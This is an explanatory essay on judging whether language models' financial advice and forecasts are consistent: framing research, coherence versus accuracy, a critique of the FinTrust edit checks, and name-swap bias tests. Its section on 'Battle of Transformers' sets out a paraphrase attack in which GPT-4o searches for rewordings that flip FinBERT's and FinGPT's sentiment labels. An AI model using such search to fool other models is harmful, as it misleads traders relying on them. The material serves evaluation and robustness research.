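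The evidence is much weaker for choices between a sure thing and a gamble, such as the disease problem. Sher and McKenzie gave people a full description of both programmes, asked which they preferred, and then had them describe the programmes to a committee. Of those who preferred the sure option, 81% described it by the number of lives saved, compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble. But people tended to describe the gamble by both its good and bad outcomes, whereas the disease problem describes both programmes in terms of lives saved or both in terms of deaths. McKenzie and colleagues concede that nobody has shown that the choice between these two wordings gives a listener a reason to prefer one programme.

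A prompt that gives one investment's chance of success or of failure describes a single proportion in one of two ways, so it is more like the basketball question than the disease problem. Information leakage is therefore a plausible explanation when a model's advice changes between such prompts, although the experiments on people do not show that it is the right one.

### Reading "200" as "at least 200"

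In the disease problem, researchers usually show that "200 will be saved" matches "400 will die" by subtracting from 600. Mandel (2015), in *Communicating numeric quantities in context*, objects that this works only if readers take both numbers as exact. In ordinary English, "200 will be saved" can mean that at least 200 will be. Saving at least 200 people is better than letting at least 400 die, so someone who reads the numbers this way has a good reason to answer the two versions differently.

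Mandel tested this in an experiment first published in 2014, using a version of the problem about 600 people in a war-torn region. Some participants read the usual wording, and others read one that stated both outcomes, such as "200 people will be saved and 400 people will not be saved". He then asked them what they had taken the number in the sure option to mean.

| Reading of the number | Usual wording | Both outcomes stated |
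|---|---|---|
| At least | 64% | 24% |
| Exactly | 30% | 59% |
| At most | 6% | 17% |

With the usual wording, only people who reported the "at least" reading showed a framing effect. The effect disappeared when both options stated all their outcomes. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* likewise reports that adding the missing half of the sure option radically changes the result.

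If the "at least" reading caused the effect, adding the word "exactly" should also remove it. In another of Mandel's studies, 58% of people chose the sure option when it was described in terms of lives saved, and 26% when it was described in terms of deaths. With "exactly" added, the figures were 59% and 43%. The gap halved, but with about 38 people in each condition, the reduction was not statistically significant.

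Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson (2013), in *Exactly*, repeated the study with about 98 people in each condition and found a strong framing effect even with the word "exactly" added. Their colleague Uri Simonsohn also uses "exactly" when he runs the problem in his classes. Over two years and 250 students, 63% chose the certain option when it was described as saving 200 people, and 25% chose it when it was described as letting 400 die.

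So stating both outcomes seems to work where "exactly" does not. But a full statement fixes the number and also shows every reader both the good and the bad outcome, so its success is not good evidence that the "at least" reading was the cause.

The objection is even weaker for money. McKenzie and colleagues doubt that people read a sure gain or loss in a money gamble as "at least" that amount. Mandel cites an experiment in which two forecasters predicted how much of 600,000 Norwegian kroner an investor would save. One predicted 250,000 and the other 150,000, and the true figure was 200,000. He reports that people judged the higher forecast more accurate, and he takes this as support for the "at least" reading. But under that reading the lower forecast was true and the higher one false, so the result as he describes it seems to count against it.

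### Unsettled preferences

Expected utility theory assumes that, for any two options, a person either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them, an assumption economists call completeness. McKenzie and colleagues see no reason why a rational person's values must be so precise. Someone might value a hat somewhere between $10 and $20, with no exact price at which buying it becomes a mistake.

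An investor might have no settled preference between $400 for certain and an even chance of $300 or $500. This differs from indifference, because an indifferent investor would choose either option if it paid a dollar more, while an extra dollar may not settle the matter for someone who has never decided how much safety is worth. If the undecided investor takes the $400 under one wording and the gamble under another, neither choice is worse by the investor's own values.

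McKenzie and colleagues accept that two such choices can still be harmful together, as in Tversky and Kahneman's pair of decisions, which left most people $10 worse off. The defence also does not apply to forecasts. An investor may have no settled view on how much risk to take, but the retailer's profit will either exceed $100 million or not.

In *Agamemnon and Climate Change*, a chapter of his book *Frame It Again*, the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez (2020) considers people who prefer A to B and B to C while knowing that A and C are the same outcome under different descriptions. In the Greek myth, Agamemnon's fleet cannot sail unless he sacrifices his daughter to the goddess Artemis. He would rather obey Artemis than fail his fleet, and rather fail his fleet than murder his daughter, although he knows that obeying Artemis means killing her. Bermúdez argues that such preferences can be rational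 because each description brings out reasons that the other leaves in the background.

*Frames, trade-offs, and perspectives* (2022) replies that this confuses preferences about outcomes with preferences about aspects of outcomes. Agamemnon values obedience and is horrified by the killing, and he has to weigh one against the other as in any hard decision. This seems right, since the fleet will either sail or stay. Even if Bermúdez is right about Agamemnon, his argument does little to justify a model changing its advice when a 60% chance of success is described as a 40% chance of failure. Both descriptions concern the same possible profit and loss, and the second doesn't seem to bring out any new reason.

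### Whether people think their answers should match

Tversky and Kahneman reported that people who gave conflicting answers also wished to be consistent. If so, those people had failed by their own standard. McKenzie and colleagues point out that Tversky and Kahneman gave no figures for this. In 1993, Frisch reported that among people who answered the two versions of the disease problem differently, 69% in one experiment and 47% in another said afterwards that the versions deserved the same treatment.

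McKenzie and colleagues add three experiments that they had not yet published separately. In one, a doctor could tell a patient either that a treatment cures 80% of patients or that 20% remain sick. Just over half of participants thought it would be in the patient's interest to let the doctor's choice of wording influence her. Reading an argument for or against this made no significant difference to participants' answers. The majority may well have been right, since a doctor usually knows more than the patient about how the treatment compares with others.

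In the second experiment, 45% of people gave different ratings to "85% lean" and "15% fat" beef. When the researchers showed them both labels side by side and pointed out that only the wording differed, just 15% of participants changed a rating. The third experiment used the disease problem, where information leakage is a weaker justification for different answers. About 20% of participants switched, and they rated switching as somewhat reasonable, at an average of 1.3 on a scale from −3 to 3. Those who had not switched gave it 0.1. These last figures cover only the 53% of participants who passed a comprehension question. The researchers note that a 2022 study by Nielsen and Rehbeck took a different approach and reached rather different results.

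Many people, then, do not accept description invariance as a rule for their own answers. That undermines the claim that they fail by their own standard, but their answers may still be unsound, because people can be wrong about what is reasonable.

### What a fair pair of prompts needs

Before calling a model's changed advice irrational, a researcher should rule out other explanations for the change. Four features of the test would help.

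| Feature | Example | Explanation it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Both outcomes | "There is a 60% chance of a profit and a 40% chance of a loss." | The model filled in the missing half differently |
| Exact quantities | "The profit would be exactly $100 and the loss exactly $100." | The model read a number as a minimum |
| Origin of the wording | "A coin toss decided which chance this message mentions." | The model inferred something about the writer |
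| Both versions together | The two one-sided statements side by side, with the question of whether they call for the same advice | The model sees a difference that it considers relevant |

If both prompts state both outcomes, they can differ only in the order of those outcomes, so the researcher can't test the effect of mentioning one outcome alone. A prompt that states both is more useful as a baseline. If a model recommends the investment after that prompt and after "60% chance of profit" but not after "40% chance of loss", the researcher knows that the loss wording changed the advice.

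Published tests of language models already have some of these features. Zhang, Cui and colleagues' decision scenarios give numerical probabilities, but each version describes only one side of them. Fluri and colleagues had GPT-4 answer questions and their opposites together, but asked for probabilities rather than advice. It is unclear whether anyone has compared one-sided prompts with a full statement of both outcomes, or told a model how the prompt's wording was chosen.

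The sentence about the coin toss would be the most informative addition. If the advice still differs between two separate prompts that each include it, information leakage cannot justify the difference, because the model cannot infer the writer's opinion from the wording. Putting both versions in one prompt also removes the signal, because the writer no longer appears to have picked one of them. But a model that gives matching advice there may still have had a good reason to give different advice when it saw each version alone.

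## The case that agreement proves little

A model can give the same answer to every version of a question and be wrong every time. Some psychologists and economists therefore treat consistency as weak evidence of good reasoning. They would rather measure how often the answers turn out to be true, or how well the advice serves the person who follows it, and a consistency check measures neither.

### Coherence and correspondence

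Polonioli (2015), in *The uses and abuses of the coherence–correspondence distinction*, credits the psychologist Kenneth Hammond with introducing coherence and correspondence as two standards of good judgement. Correspondence means agreement with the facts, which for a forecast means accuracy. Hammond argued that researchers' verdicts on people's competence depend on which standard the researchers apply. In his 2007 book, he favoured a middle approach that draws on both, according to *Kenneth Hammond, PhD*, a profile by FABBS, a federation of scientific societies.

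*How Bad Is Incoherence?* (Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig, 2016) gives an example in which coherence and accuracy conflict. Someone who is 99% sure that HIV does not cause AIDS, and gives a 1% chance that it does, is coherent. Someone who gives a 99.9% chance that it does and a 1% chance that it does not is incoherent, because the probabilities add up to 100.9%. But the second person would support the right treatment. South Africa's government under Thabo Mbeki acted on something like the first belief, and by one estimate about 330,000 people died as a result.

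### How often incoherence has proved costly

Arkes and colleagues searched for evidence that incoherent agents actually suffer the losses that the sure-loss argument describes as possible. They began with the "money pump", in which someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A keeps paying to swap each option for the one they prefer. In 107 articles, they found no demonstration that anyone had been continually exploited in this way.

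Arkes and colleagues also looked at preference reversals, in which a person chooses one lottery over another but sets a higher selling price on the lottery they rejected. Of 1,036 articles, only four tested whether this left anyone worse off. In one of the four, experimenters made trades that exploited the reversals. The reversal rate started at 33%, fell by half after three rounds and dropped below 5% after the ninth. For framing effects, the only evidence that people ended up worse off was indirect and came from negotiation exercises, some of which counted towards business students' grades. Arkes and colleagues asked roughly 1,000 researchers for further examples and received ten studies. They thought only one deserved a closer look, and its bets were hypothetical.

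They acknowledge that a lack of evidence for costs is not evidence that there are none. Only four of the 1,036 articles tested for a cost, so hardly anyone seems to have looked. Tversky and Kahneman's pair of decisions does show a tiny cost. When Tversky and Kahneman divided the amounts by 50, the combination that most people chose was 20 cents worse in every outcome.

The experiments on exploitation are also less reassuring about language models than about people. Participants stopped reversing their preferences after losing money, but a model that starts each conversation afresh has no record of earlier losses. A trader who found an inconsistency in its prices could exploit it repeatedly until the developer changed the model.

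Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016) offer a more direct challenge, because they measured both consistency and accuracy in the same people. They asked 125 academics, nearly all of them economists, about a blood test for prostate cancer. The questions covered how common the disease is, how often the test gives the right result for men with and without it, and how likely a man who tests positive is to have it. Bayes' rule links these numbers, so the researchers could check whether each person's estimates were consistent with one another. They also compared the estimates with the medical evidence. Arkes and colleagues report that the correlation between consistency and accuracy was zero, and that the most consistent economist had the least accurate beliefs. The study covers one topic and one unusual group, but economists are trained in this kind of consistency.

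Arkes and colleagues still value coherence where it serves another purpose, such as fairness. In one experiment, judges and other legal professionals read rape cases in which the only evidence was a DNA match. When the files gave the test's reliability as conditional probabilities, 45% found the defendant guilty, compared with 32% when the files gave the same information as counts of people, such as how many in every 100,000 would match by coincidence. A verdict should not depend on which format an expert chooses. Two clients with the same savings and needs have a similar complaint if a model advises them differently because they worded their questions differently, even if nobody can prove which advice was wrong.

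### Sen and the last apple

In *Internal Consistency of Choice*, the economist Amartya Sen (1993) questions whether an observer who looks only at a person's choices can call them consistent or inconsistent. He calls the idea "essentially confused". His criticism covers, among other things, the rule in many theories of choice that a person who picks an option from a long menu should also pick it from any shorter menu that still contains it. Bossert and Suzumura (2008) quote his example of a dinner guest in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*.

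1. A fruit basket reaches the guest with one apple left. She would like it, but she takes nothing, because taking the last one would be rude.
2. If the basket had held two apples, she would have taken one.
3. Her choices break the rule. She picks an apple from the longer menu, but not from the shorter menu that still contains that apple.
4. She has nevertheless followed one aim throughout, which is to have an apple if good manners allow it. A guest who cared only about fruit would have no such explanation for the same choices.
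5. The choices alone therefore cannot settle whether she is consistent. An observer also needs to know her objectives, values or norms.

The same pattern could arise at a broker whose staff may buy shares in a new offering but must leave the last lot for clients. An employee who asks a model what to do gets the answer "buy nothing" when one lot is left and "buy one" when two are left. A researcher who didn't know the firm's rule would record an inconsistency. A model that answered "buy one" in both cases would pass the check but give her bad advice when only one lot was left.

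Bossert and Suzumura reply that a theory of choice can include such norms. They list the options that a norm forbids on each menu and test whether the person's choices among the remaining options fit a single preference. The norm forbids taking the apple when only one is left, so the guest's behaviour fits a simple preference for apples. This keeps the test usable, but the norm has to come from something other than the choices. Otherwise a defender could invent norms that forbid whatever the person did not pick, and every pattern of choice would pass. A researcher who tests a model's advice should therefore state the client's aims and constraints in the prompt before seeing any answers.

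Sen's argument is much weaker against checks on forecasts. A guest may want fruit, want to be polite, or both, but an investor who asks for the probability of a profit above $100 million wants a number that fits the evidence.

### The forecaster that always answers 50%

A forecaster that gives 0.50 to every yes-or-no question passes paraphrase and complement checks, but not every check. Suppose a second forecaster gives every retailer a 0.90 chance of a profit above $100 million, a 0.05 chance of a profit from $80 million to $100 million, and a 0.05 chance of anything lower. It calculates all its other answers from these three probabilities.

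| Check | Always 0.50 | Fixed at 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase: above $100 million, in two wordings | 0.50 and 0.50: pass | 0.90 and 0.90: pass |
| Complement: above $100 million; not above | 0.50 + 0.50 = 1: pass | 0.90 + 0.10 = 1: pass |
| Nested events: above $100 million; at least $80 million | 0.50 and 0.50: pass | 0.90 and 0.95: pass |
| Three-way partition: above $100 million; $80 million to $100 million; below $80 million | 0.50 + 0.50 + 0.50 = 1.50: fail | 0.90 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 1: pass |

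In a three-way partition, exactly one of three outcomes must happen, so their probabilities must sum to 1. The forecaster that always answers 0.50 fails this check because its three answers sum to 1.5. No check of this kind can detect the other forecaster, because its probabilities obey every rule of probability.

The forecaster that passes every test may also be the less accurate of the two. If 30% of the retailers earn more than $100 million, its answer of 0.90 gives it an average Brier score of 0.3 × 0.01 + 0.7 × 0.81 = 0.57 on that question. The forecaster that always answers 0.50 scores 0.25, and lower scores are better.

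### Finding the faults that agreement hides

A researcher can check whether a model gives the same answer regardless of the facts by changing a fact that should matter. If the prompt adds that the retailer has closed half its shops and the probability does not change, the model is not using that information. The same test would catch a model that predicts a higher share price after every earnings call. Rewording a call would not reveal this problem, because the prediction should stay the same anyway.

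A consistent bias is harder to detect, because a model may respond sensibly to news and still overestimate every retailer's chance of making a profit above $100 million. The researcher has to wait for the retailers' results and compare the average predicted probability with the share that made more than $100 million. If the bias favours particular companies, swapping the company names in the questions may reveal it sooner.

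Some models may avoid contradiction by giving no definite answers. A model that answers "uncertain" to every question about an investment never changes its recommendation, so a test that counts changed recommendations gives it a perfect score. Researchers can detect this by adding questions with an obvious answer, such as whether to accept $450 or $400 when both are certain and nothing else differs. Reporting the share of definite answers next to the rate of disagreement also helps.

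The disease problem is famous, so a model may also have learned from discussions of it that the two versions should get the same answer. It could then pass the published version while its advice on unfamiliar problems still changed with the wording. To check for this, a researcher can keep the structure and replace the story and numbers, for example by asking about a plan that saves 240 of a bank's 720 branches. If the model passes the famous version and fails the new one, its success probably depended on the familiar text.

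### What a failed check still proves

These examples don't make a failed check less informative, because inconsistent beliefs cannot all be true. Fluri and colleagues could not verify any of the forecasts they collected from two OpenAI models, but they concluded from the many large violations of consistency that the forecasts were unreliable.

Paleka and colleagues point out that a researcher who treated every departure from the rules of probability, however small, as decisive would have to reject a forecaster after a single violation. They consider this too strict to be useful, and propose a statistical threshold that a violation must exceed before it counts.

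Philosophers have tried to show that incoherence is a fault in itself, even when nobody places a bet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* gives one such argument for outright beliefs. Suppose a true belief earns 1 point, a false belief loses 2, and having no opinion scores 0. A person scores −1, whatever the retailer reports, if they believe both that its profit will exceed $100 million and that it will not. Having no opinion on either claim would always be better, because it scores 0.

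Joyce (1998), in *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism*, proved a corresponding theorem for probabilities, known as accuracy dominance. It shows that for every incoherent set of probabilities, there is a coherent set that is more accurate in every possible outcome. The theorem holds for any measure of inaccuracy that meets six conditions, as the Brier score does. One condition is that moving a single probability closer to the truth must reduce inaccuracy. Another is that when two sets of probabilities are equally inaccurate, the set halfway between them must be more accurate than either.

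For the retailer, the incoherent answers are 0.65 and 0.50. To find a coherent rival, subtract half the excess of 0.15 from each, which gives 0.575 and 0.425. If the profit exceeds $100 million, the Brier score improves from 0.186 to 0.181. If it does not, the score improves from 0.336 to 0.331. For any complement pair a and b, this correction improves the score by

(a + b − 1)² / 4

in both outcomes, which here is 0.0056. The improvement is certain, and it requires no information about the retailer, but it is very small.

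The result depends on the measure. If the researcher instead used the average absolute gap between probability and outcome, the original answers would score 0.425 if the profit exceeded $100 million and 0.575 if it did not. The corrected pair would get the same scores, and no coherent pair would do better in both cases. Joyce's conditions exclude this measure. It is also suspect because a forecaster who believes an event has a 60% chance would expect a better score from stating 100%.

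In *Joyce's Argument for Probabilism*, Maher objects that two of the six conditions are implausible and that the proof fails without them. Arguments like Joyce's now more often assume a strictly proper scoring rule, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms*. Under such a rule, for example the Brier score, forecasters expect their best score only when they state the probabilities they actually believe.

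Joyce's theorem guarantees only that some coherent set of probabilities is better than an incoherent one. In the retailer example, a coherent pair beats 0.65 and 0.50 in both outcomes only if its first number lies between about 0.568 and 0.580. A model that switched to 0.90 and 0.10 would become coherent, but its score would get much worse if the profit fell short. The forecaster that always answers 0.50 can become coherent on the three-way partition without using any information about the retailer. If it gives each outcome a probability of one third, its Brier score improves from 0.25 to 0.22 whatever happens.

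The theorem also does not identify which answer was wrong. If the evidence supports 0.65, the forecaster should keep that number and change 0.50 to 0.35, instead of moving both. Pettigrew (2013) notes in *Accuracy and Evidence* that accuracy does not seem to be the only goal for degrees of belief, since they should also match the evidence.

The theorem is compatible with the zero correlation among the economists, because Joyce compares an incoherent forecaster with a corrected version of the same forecaster, while Berg and colleagues compared people who knew different amounts about cancer screening. Differences in knowledge can easily outweigh a gain of 0.0056, so only forecasts with known outcomes can show whether the more consistent of two models is also more accurate.

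## Whether edited earnings calls still ask the same question

Yang and colleagues could compare consistency with accuracy because they tested models on past earnings calls and knew what each share price had done afterwards. They believed their test, FinTrust, was the first tool for checking whether share-price predictions from text follow a sensible logic. (*FINTRUST*, by Hu, Hu and colleagues (2025), is a different benchmark.) Earlier researchers had attacked such models by looking for damaging words. In *A Word is Worth A Thousand Dollars* (2022), replacing one word in a quoted tweet could cause a simulated portfolio an additional loss of 32%. Yang and colleagues instead applied fixed edits to every call and decided in advance what effect each should have on the prediction.

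The models in FinTrust are older than chat models, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems. The edits are still worth examining because anyone who changes a document and assumes what the new answer should be faces the same difficulties.

### Four edits and a score

Yang and colleagues used transcripts of 576 earnings calls by companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. They trained their models on the earliest 70% of the calls, tuned them on the next 10%, and tested them on the most recent 20%. From each transcript, the models predicted whether the company's closing share price would be higher or lower 3, 7, 15 or 30 days later. The published scores are multiples of 1/113, which implies that the test set contained 113 calls.

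| Edit | Example | Required prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | In a sentence about the cost of raw materials, "decreased" becomes "increased" | The opposite |
| Symmetric | In the same sentence, "with a change of 30% compared with last year" moves from the end to the beginning | The same |
| Additive | The sentence about lower costs is followed by one about the convenience of the company's products | The same, if both texts have the same label |
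| Transitive | "We believe that our products" becomes "Apple Inc. believe that Apple Inc.'s products" | The same |

The negation edit uses a list of common antonym pairs and applies throughout the transcript. Yang and colleagues describe all four edits as preserving meaning, although the negation edit is supposed to reverse it.

For a model f and N test calls, the negation score is the share of calls for which the prediction changes:

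C_neg = (number of calls with f(x) ≠ f(edited x)) / N

The other three scores are the share of calls for which the prediction stays the same. The overall score is the plain average:

C = (C_neg + C_sym + C_add + C_tra) / 4

Before testing forecasts, the researchers checked BERT and related language models, which predict a missing word and form the basis of many forecasting systems. After a passage about falling costs, for example, a model should assign a higher probability to "increased" than to "decreased" as the description of next quarter's expected return. The share of sensible choices ranged from 70.13% for DistilBERT to 82.70% for the larger version of RoBERTa. A version of BERT trained on financial text scored 72.40%, barely more than the ordinary version's 71.33%.

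The models scored an average of 86.09% when the missing word was positive and 63.91% when it was negative. A bias towards positive words would produce this gap. A model that always chose the positive word would score 100% on the first group and 0% on the second.

The forecasting models had a similar problem. Event reduces a text to a list of events before making a prediction. HTML is a network designed for long transcripts, MDRM was originally a model of share-price volatility, and XGBoost combines many decision trees. The table gives each model's lowest and highest score over the four forecast periods. The last row shows a hypothetical model that predicts "increase" for every text.

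| Model | Negation | Symmetric | Additive | Transitive | Average of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event | 0.018–0.106 | 0.929–0.982 | 0.664–0.947 | 0.938–0.991 | 0.644–0.739 |
| HTML | 0.009–0.212 | 0.796–0.991 | 0.655–0.894 | 0.850–0.991 | 0.628–0.699 |
| MDRM | 0.053–0.248 | 0.655–0.894 | 0.301–0.894 | 0.823–0.973 | 0.524–0.706 |
| XGBoost | 0.071–0.354 | 0.973–1.000 | 0.487–0.522 | 0.673–0.788 | 0.566–0.653 |
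| Always "increase" | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |

### The model that always says "increase"

The hypothetical model, which ignores the text of the call, averages 0.75. This is higher than all sixteen averages in the study, the highest of which is Event's 0.739 at 7 days. A model that tossed a coin for every text would score about 0.50 on each edit, and every real model scored between these two baselines.

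The average favours the constant model because three of the four edits reward a prediction that stays the same and only one rewards a prediction that changes. One remedy is to average the three same-answer scores first, then average the result with the negation score. The constant model and the coin would then both score 0.50. Event at 7 days would fall from 0.739 to 0.504, and the best score would be 0.553, for XGBoost at 30 days, which ranks eighth of sixteen under the original average. Only five of the sixteen scores would exceed 0.50. Reporting the four scores separately is better still, because a near-zero negation score next to near-perfect scores on the other three edits is a clear sign that a model may be ignoring the text.

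Event was close to being a constant model. Yang and colleagues report accuracy along with F1 and the Matthews correlation, two other measures of how well a model sorts cases into two groups. Together, these figures show how often Event predicted "increase".

| Forecast period | Shares that rose, of 113 | "Increase" predictions by Event | Correct predictions by Event | Correct if always "increase" |
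|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 46 | 112 | 47 | 46 |
| 7 days | 58 | 112 | 59 | 58 |
| 15 days | 64 | 110 | 67 | 64 |
| 30 days | 71 | 112 | 72 | 71 |

The most consistent model in the study got between one and three more calls right than giving the same answer every time would have. Event's accuracy rose from 41.6% at 3 days to 63.7% at 30 days mainly because more of the shares had gone up by then. HTML, which had the highest accuracy at 30 days, predicted "increase" for 111 of the 113 calls.

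### What the edits did to accuracy and profit

The researchers' main evidence that inconsistency matters is that every model's accuracy, averaged over the four periods, fell after the edits. They report that the falls were statistically significant. But when they marked predictions on negated calls, they reversed the correct answers, so a share that had risen counted as having fallen. Under this rule, even a model that always makes the same prediction loses accuracy.

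| Model | Original calls | All four edits | Three edits, without negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTML | 54.6% | 52.1% | 53.6% |
| MDRM | 55.5% | 50.4% | 51.0% |
| Event | 54.2% | 51.2% | 53.5% |
| XGBoost | 51.5% | 50.7% | 52.0% |
| Always "increase" | 52.9% | 51.4% | 52.9% |

Without negation, HTML and Event lose about one percentage point, or roughly one call in 113, and XGBoost improves slightly. Only MDRM still does much worse, mainly because of the additive edit. The reversed answers also explain why, in the published results, HTML and Event became more accurate at 3 days once the calls were edited. Most shares had fallen by then, so reversing the answers made "increase" the better guess.

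The trading simulation bought a share if the model predicted an increase and otherwise sold it short, which earns money if the price falls. Every trade was the same size and there were no transaction costs. HTML's profit ratio, its return divided by the money invested, fell from 3.752 on the original calls to 3.359 on the edited ones. Event's fell from 3.720 to 3.535 and MDRM's from 3.495 to 2.384, while XGBoost's rose from -0.515 to 0.296. Buying every share would have given a ratio of 3.681, so HTML and Event were slightly ahead of that strategy before the edits and behind it afterwards.

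Almost all of HTML's fall came from the additive edit, which joins two calls and reduced its profit ratio to 2.282. The other three edits left the ratio between 3.713 and 3.720. A joined input doesn't clearly correspond to a trade in either company's shares, so it is hard to say what this fall means for an investor.

The simulation also treats negation in the opposite way from the accuracy test. HTML predicted "increase" for 112 of the 113 negated calls and still earned 3.720, which is possible only if the simulation used the real price changes. If HTML had reversed all its predictions, as the negation check requires, its profit of 3.752 would have become a loss of the same size.

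Yang and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.314 between consistency and accuracy, and conclude that consistency is a useful addition to accuracy. They do not say which scores they used. The correlation between the sixteen published average consistency scores and the matching accuracy figures is about −0.05. Neither correlation is strong evidence of whether consistent models forecast better, because predicting "increase" every time raises the consistency score for every period but improves accuracy only when most shares rise.

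### Would the share price obey the rule?

Even a perfect scoring method gives misleading results if the expected answer for an edited call is wrong. Suppose investors expect a manufacturer's costs to fall by 40%, and its managers announce a fall of 30%. The share price may drop because the news is disappointing. If the managers had announced a 30% rise, the price would probably have dropped further. "Decrease" is then the right prediction for both versions of the call, but a model that gives it both times fails the negation check, which requires the prediction to change.

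A model can also fail because its forecasts are cautious. It might give a 70% chance of a price rise after the original call and 55% after the negated one, lowering its estimate only modestly because a single call is weak evidence about a share price. If it has to choose a direction, it will answer "increase" both times. That caution seems justified. *Evaluating Financial Sentiment in the Age of AI* (2026) tested twelve models that score the tone of financial text and found no statistically significant association between any of their scores and the next day's share returns.

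A fairer check would have the model give a probability and require it to fall when good news is changed to bad. The cautious forecaster would pass this check, and the constant model would fail it. The check would still depend on the edit making the news worse overall, which is easier to establish for one sentence than for a whole transcript edited by rule.

The transitive edit has the weakest justification. Yang and colleagues defend it with one example from 2017, when shares in the drug developer Nektar Therapeutics rose by 79.43% in the month after an earnings call and shares in Johnson & Johnson, a leading company in the same sector, rose by 1.91%. A gain that small could easily have come from the wider market, and a single pair of companies can't establish a rule for a whole sector. News that transforms a small company may be trivial for a large one, or harmful if the two compete. Attributing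 Nektar's statements to Johnson & Johnson also creates a false account of a different business, and a model that changes its prediction may be using information it learned about that business in training.

The additive edit is more reasonable, because joining two pieces of good news should not produce bad news. But Yang and colleagues pair calls by how the share price later moved, which the model cannot know. If the model predicts "increase" for one call and "decrease" for the other, no prediction for the joined text can match both. The mismatch then reflects an earlier forecasting error and is not new evidence of inconsistency.

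Of the four edits, only the symmetric one, which moves a clause within a sentence, comes close to keeping the question the same. The move can leave a "this" or "however" in an awkward place, but it shouldn't change a forecast about the company. MDRM changed 39 of its 113 3-day predictions after this edit, which is the study's clearest evidence of a real fault.

Yang and colleagues had two annotators check the edits by labelling 40 samples and the 160 edited versions of them. The annotators agreed almost perfectly and received an average consistency score of 0.975. Both were co-authors with advanced degrees in computer science, and presumably knew what each edit was supposed to do. Their score shows that informed readers can apply the rules consistently, but not that investors, on whom share prices depend, would respond to the edited calls as the rules require. Finance professionals who didn't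 know the rules would have been better judges, especially if they could answer that an edit made the outcome unclear.

### Rewording a sentence without changing its facts

Researchers avoid much of this trouble when they ask a model about the tone of a sentence instead of the future price of a share. A sentiment model labels a sentence as positive, negative or neutral for the company. Two sentences that report the same facts should receive the same label, whatever the market does next. Researchers can also check the model's labels against those that human annotators gave to the financial sentences in the Financial PhraseBank. If a model labels a sentence correctly and then changes its answer after a faithful paraphrase, the second answer is wrong as well as inconsistent.

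Turetken and Leippold (2024), in *Battle of Transformers*, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to search for paraphrases that would change the answers of two financial sentiment models, FinBERT and FinGPT. They report finding such paraphrases for a substantial share of the sentences in three public datasets. tommijohnsen's review of the paper, *How to Break a Financial Sentiment Model Without Changing What It Means*, describes the procedure as follows.

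1. GPT-4o writes 25 paraphrases of a sentence that keep its meaning and facts.
2. The researchers measure how similar each paraphrase is to the original according to GPT-4o, and divide this by how similar it is according to the model under attack. A high ratio identifies a paraphrase that GPT-4o treats as nearly identical and the other model treats as quite different.
3. GPT-4o confirms that the tone has not changed.
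4. The researchers try up to three of the highest-ranked paraphrases on the model.

According to the review, the attack lowered FinBERT's accuracy on the Financial PhraseBank from 97.2% to 71.0%, and FinGPT's from 99.2% to 78.5%. Both models had seen this dataset in training, so their original scores partly reflect familiarity with its phrasing. On the other two datasets, which contain tweets and news headlines, the attack changed 54% and 50% of FinBERT's answers.

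The successful paraphrases suggest that the models rely on individual words. Changing "narrowed" to "fell" in a sentence about a company's loss can switch FinBERT's label from positive to negative, although a smaller loss is good news either way. FinBERT can also label a neutral sales forecast negative if the figure is expected to "fall between" two amounts.

A model with this habit could pass FinTrust's negation check while misunderstanding both versions of the sentence about raw materials. It would read "decreased" as bad news in the original and "increased" as good news in the edited version, so its prediction would change as the check requires.

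These accuracy figures come from a deliberate search for weak points, so they do not estimate how often ordinary rewording changes an answer. In *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) used the same attack to generate paraphrases of 185 PhraseBank sentences that FinBERT had labelled correctly. They found a paraphrase that changed the answer for about 11% of sentences when they tried four randomly chosen paraphrases per sentence, about 31% when they tried 25, and about 39% when they tried every available paraphrase, usually around 35. They counted only paraphrases that another language model judged close enough to the original. A failure rate therefore means little unless the researcher also states how many versions they tried and how they chose them.

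For the same reason, an unsuccessful search is weak evidence that a model is reliable. In the 2023 working paper *Sentiment Spin*, Leippold used the older GPT-3 to rewrite financial sentences. The rewrites fooled methods that count positive and negative words on close to 99% of negative sentences, but BERT-type models were robust to them. A year later, a more targeted search with a stronger language model changed many of FinBERT's answers.

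The paraphrases need checking too. GPT-4o both wrote them and judged whether their tone had changed, so it could have approved its own mistakes. Many of the apparent failures in Terragni's tests were not real, which is a reason to have people read at least a sample of the successful attacks. Some of the published examples are easy to verify. In one, the original sentence gives a 10% rise in operating profit, to €566 million from €515 million. The paraphrase omits the percentage but keeps both amounts, so a reader can still calculate the rise.

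The effect of a changed label depends on how a trader uses it. According to the review, FinGPT's labels mostly changed from positive to neutral, which would cancel a purchase, while FinBERT's more often changed from positive to negative, which could turn a purchase into a short sale. It is less certain that either change would lose money, since a text's tone seems to be a poor predictor of the next day's returns.

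## Whether a company's name should change the reading of its news

Unlike a faithful paraphrase, which rewords the news but keeps the company, a name swap changes only the company. If a model scores the same announcement +6 for one firm and +2 for another, the gap could come from prejudice, from information about the firms that isn't in the news item, or from chance.

Before chat models were common, Chuang and Yang (2022) used probabilities from models such as BERT to detect the models' implicit stock market preferences in *Buy Tesla, Sell Ford*. Zhou and colleagues argued that methods built for BERT were hard to apply to newer models, and designed a test that needs only the score a model writes in its reply.

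### One announcement, 600 companies

Zhou and colleagues collected 300 news articles from 2023 and picked 24: nine with good news, nine with bad news and six with both. They added ten neutral exchanges in which a company answers an investor's question. They then took the names of 600 companies listed in mainland China: the 200 largest, 200 from the middle of the range and the 200 smallest. They put different companies' names into the same item and asked 23 models to score the result from −10 to +10.

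A fixed sum of money matters more to a small company than to a large one, so the researchers turned amounts into proportions. Their template also had a space for the company's industry. In their example, the drinks maker Kweichow Moutai announces that it will expand its food and drink business, and a steel company in the same template would presumably expand in steel. The test therefore seems to have swapped the industry along with the name, at least in some items.

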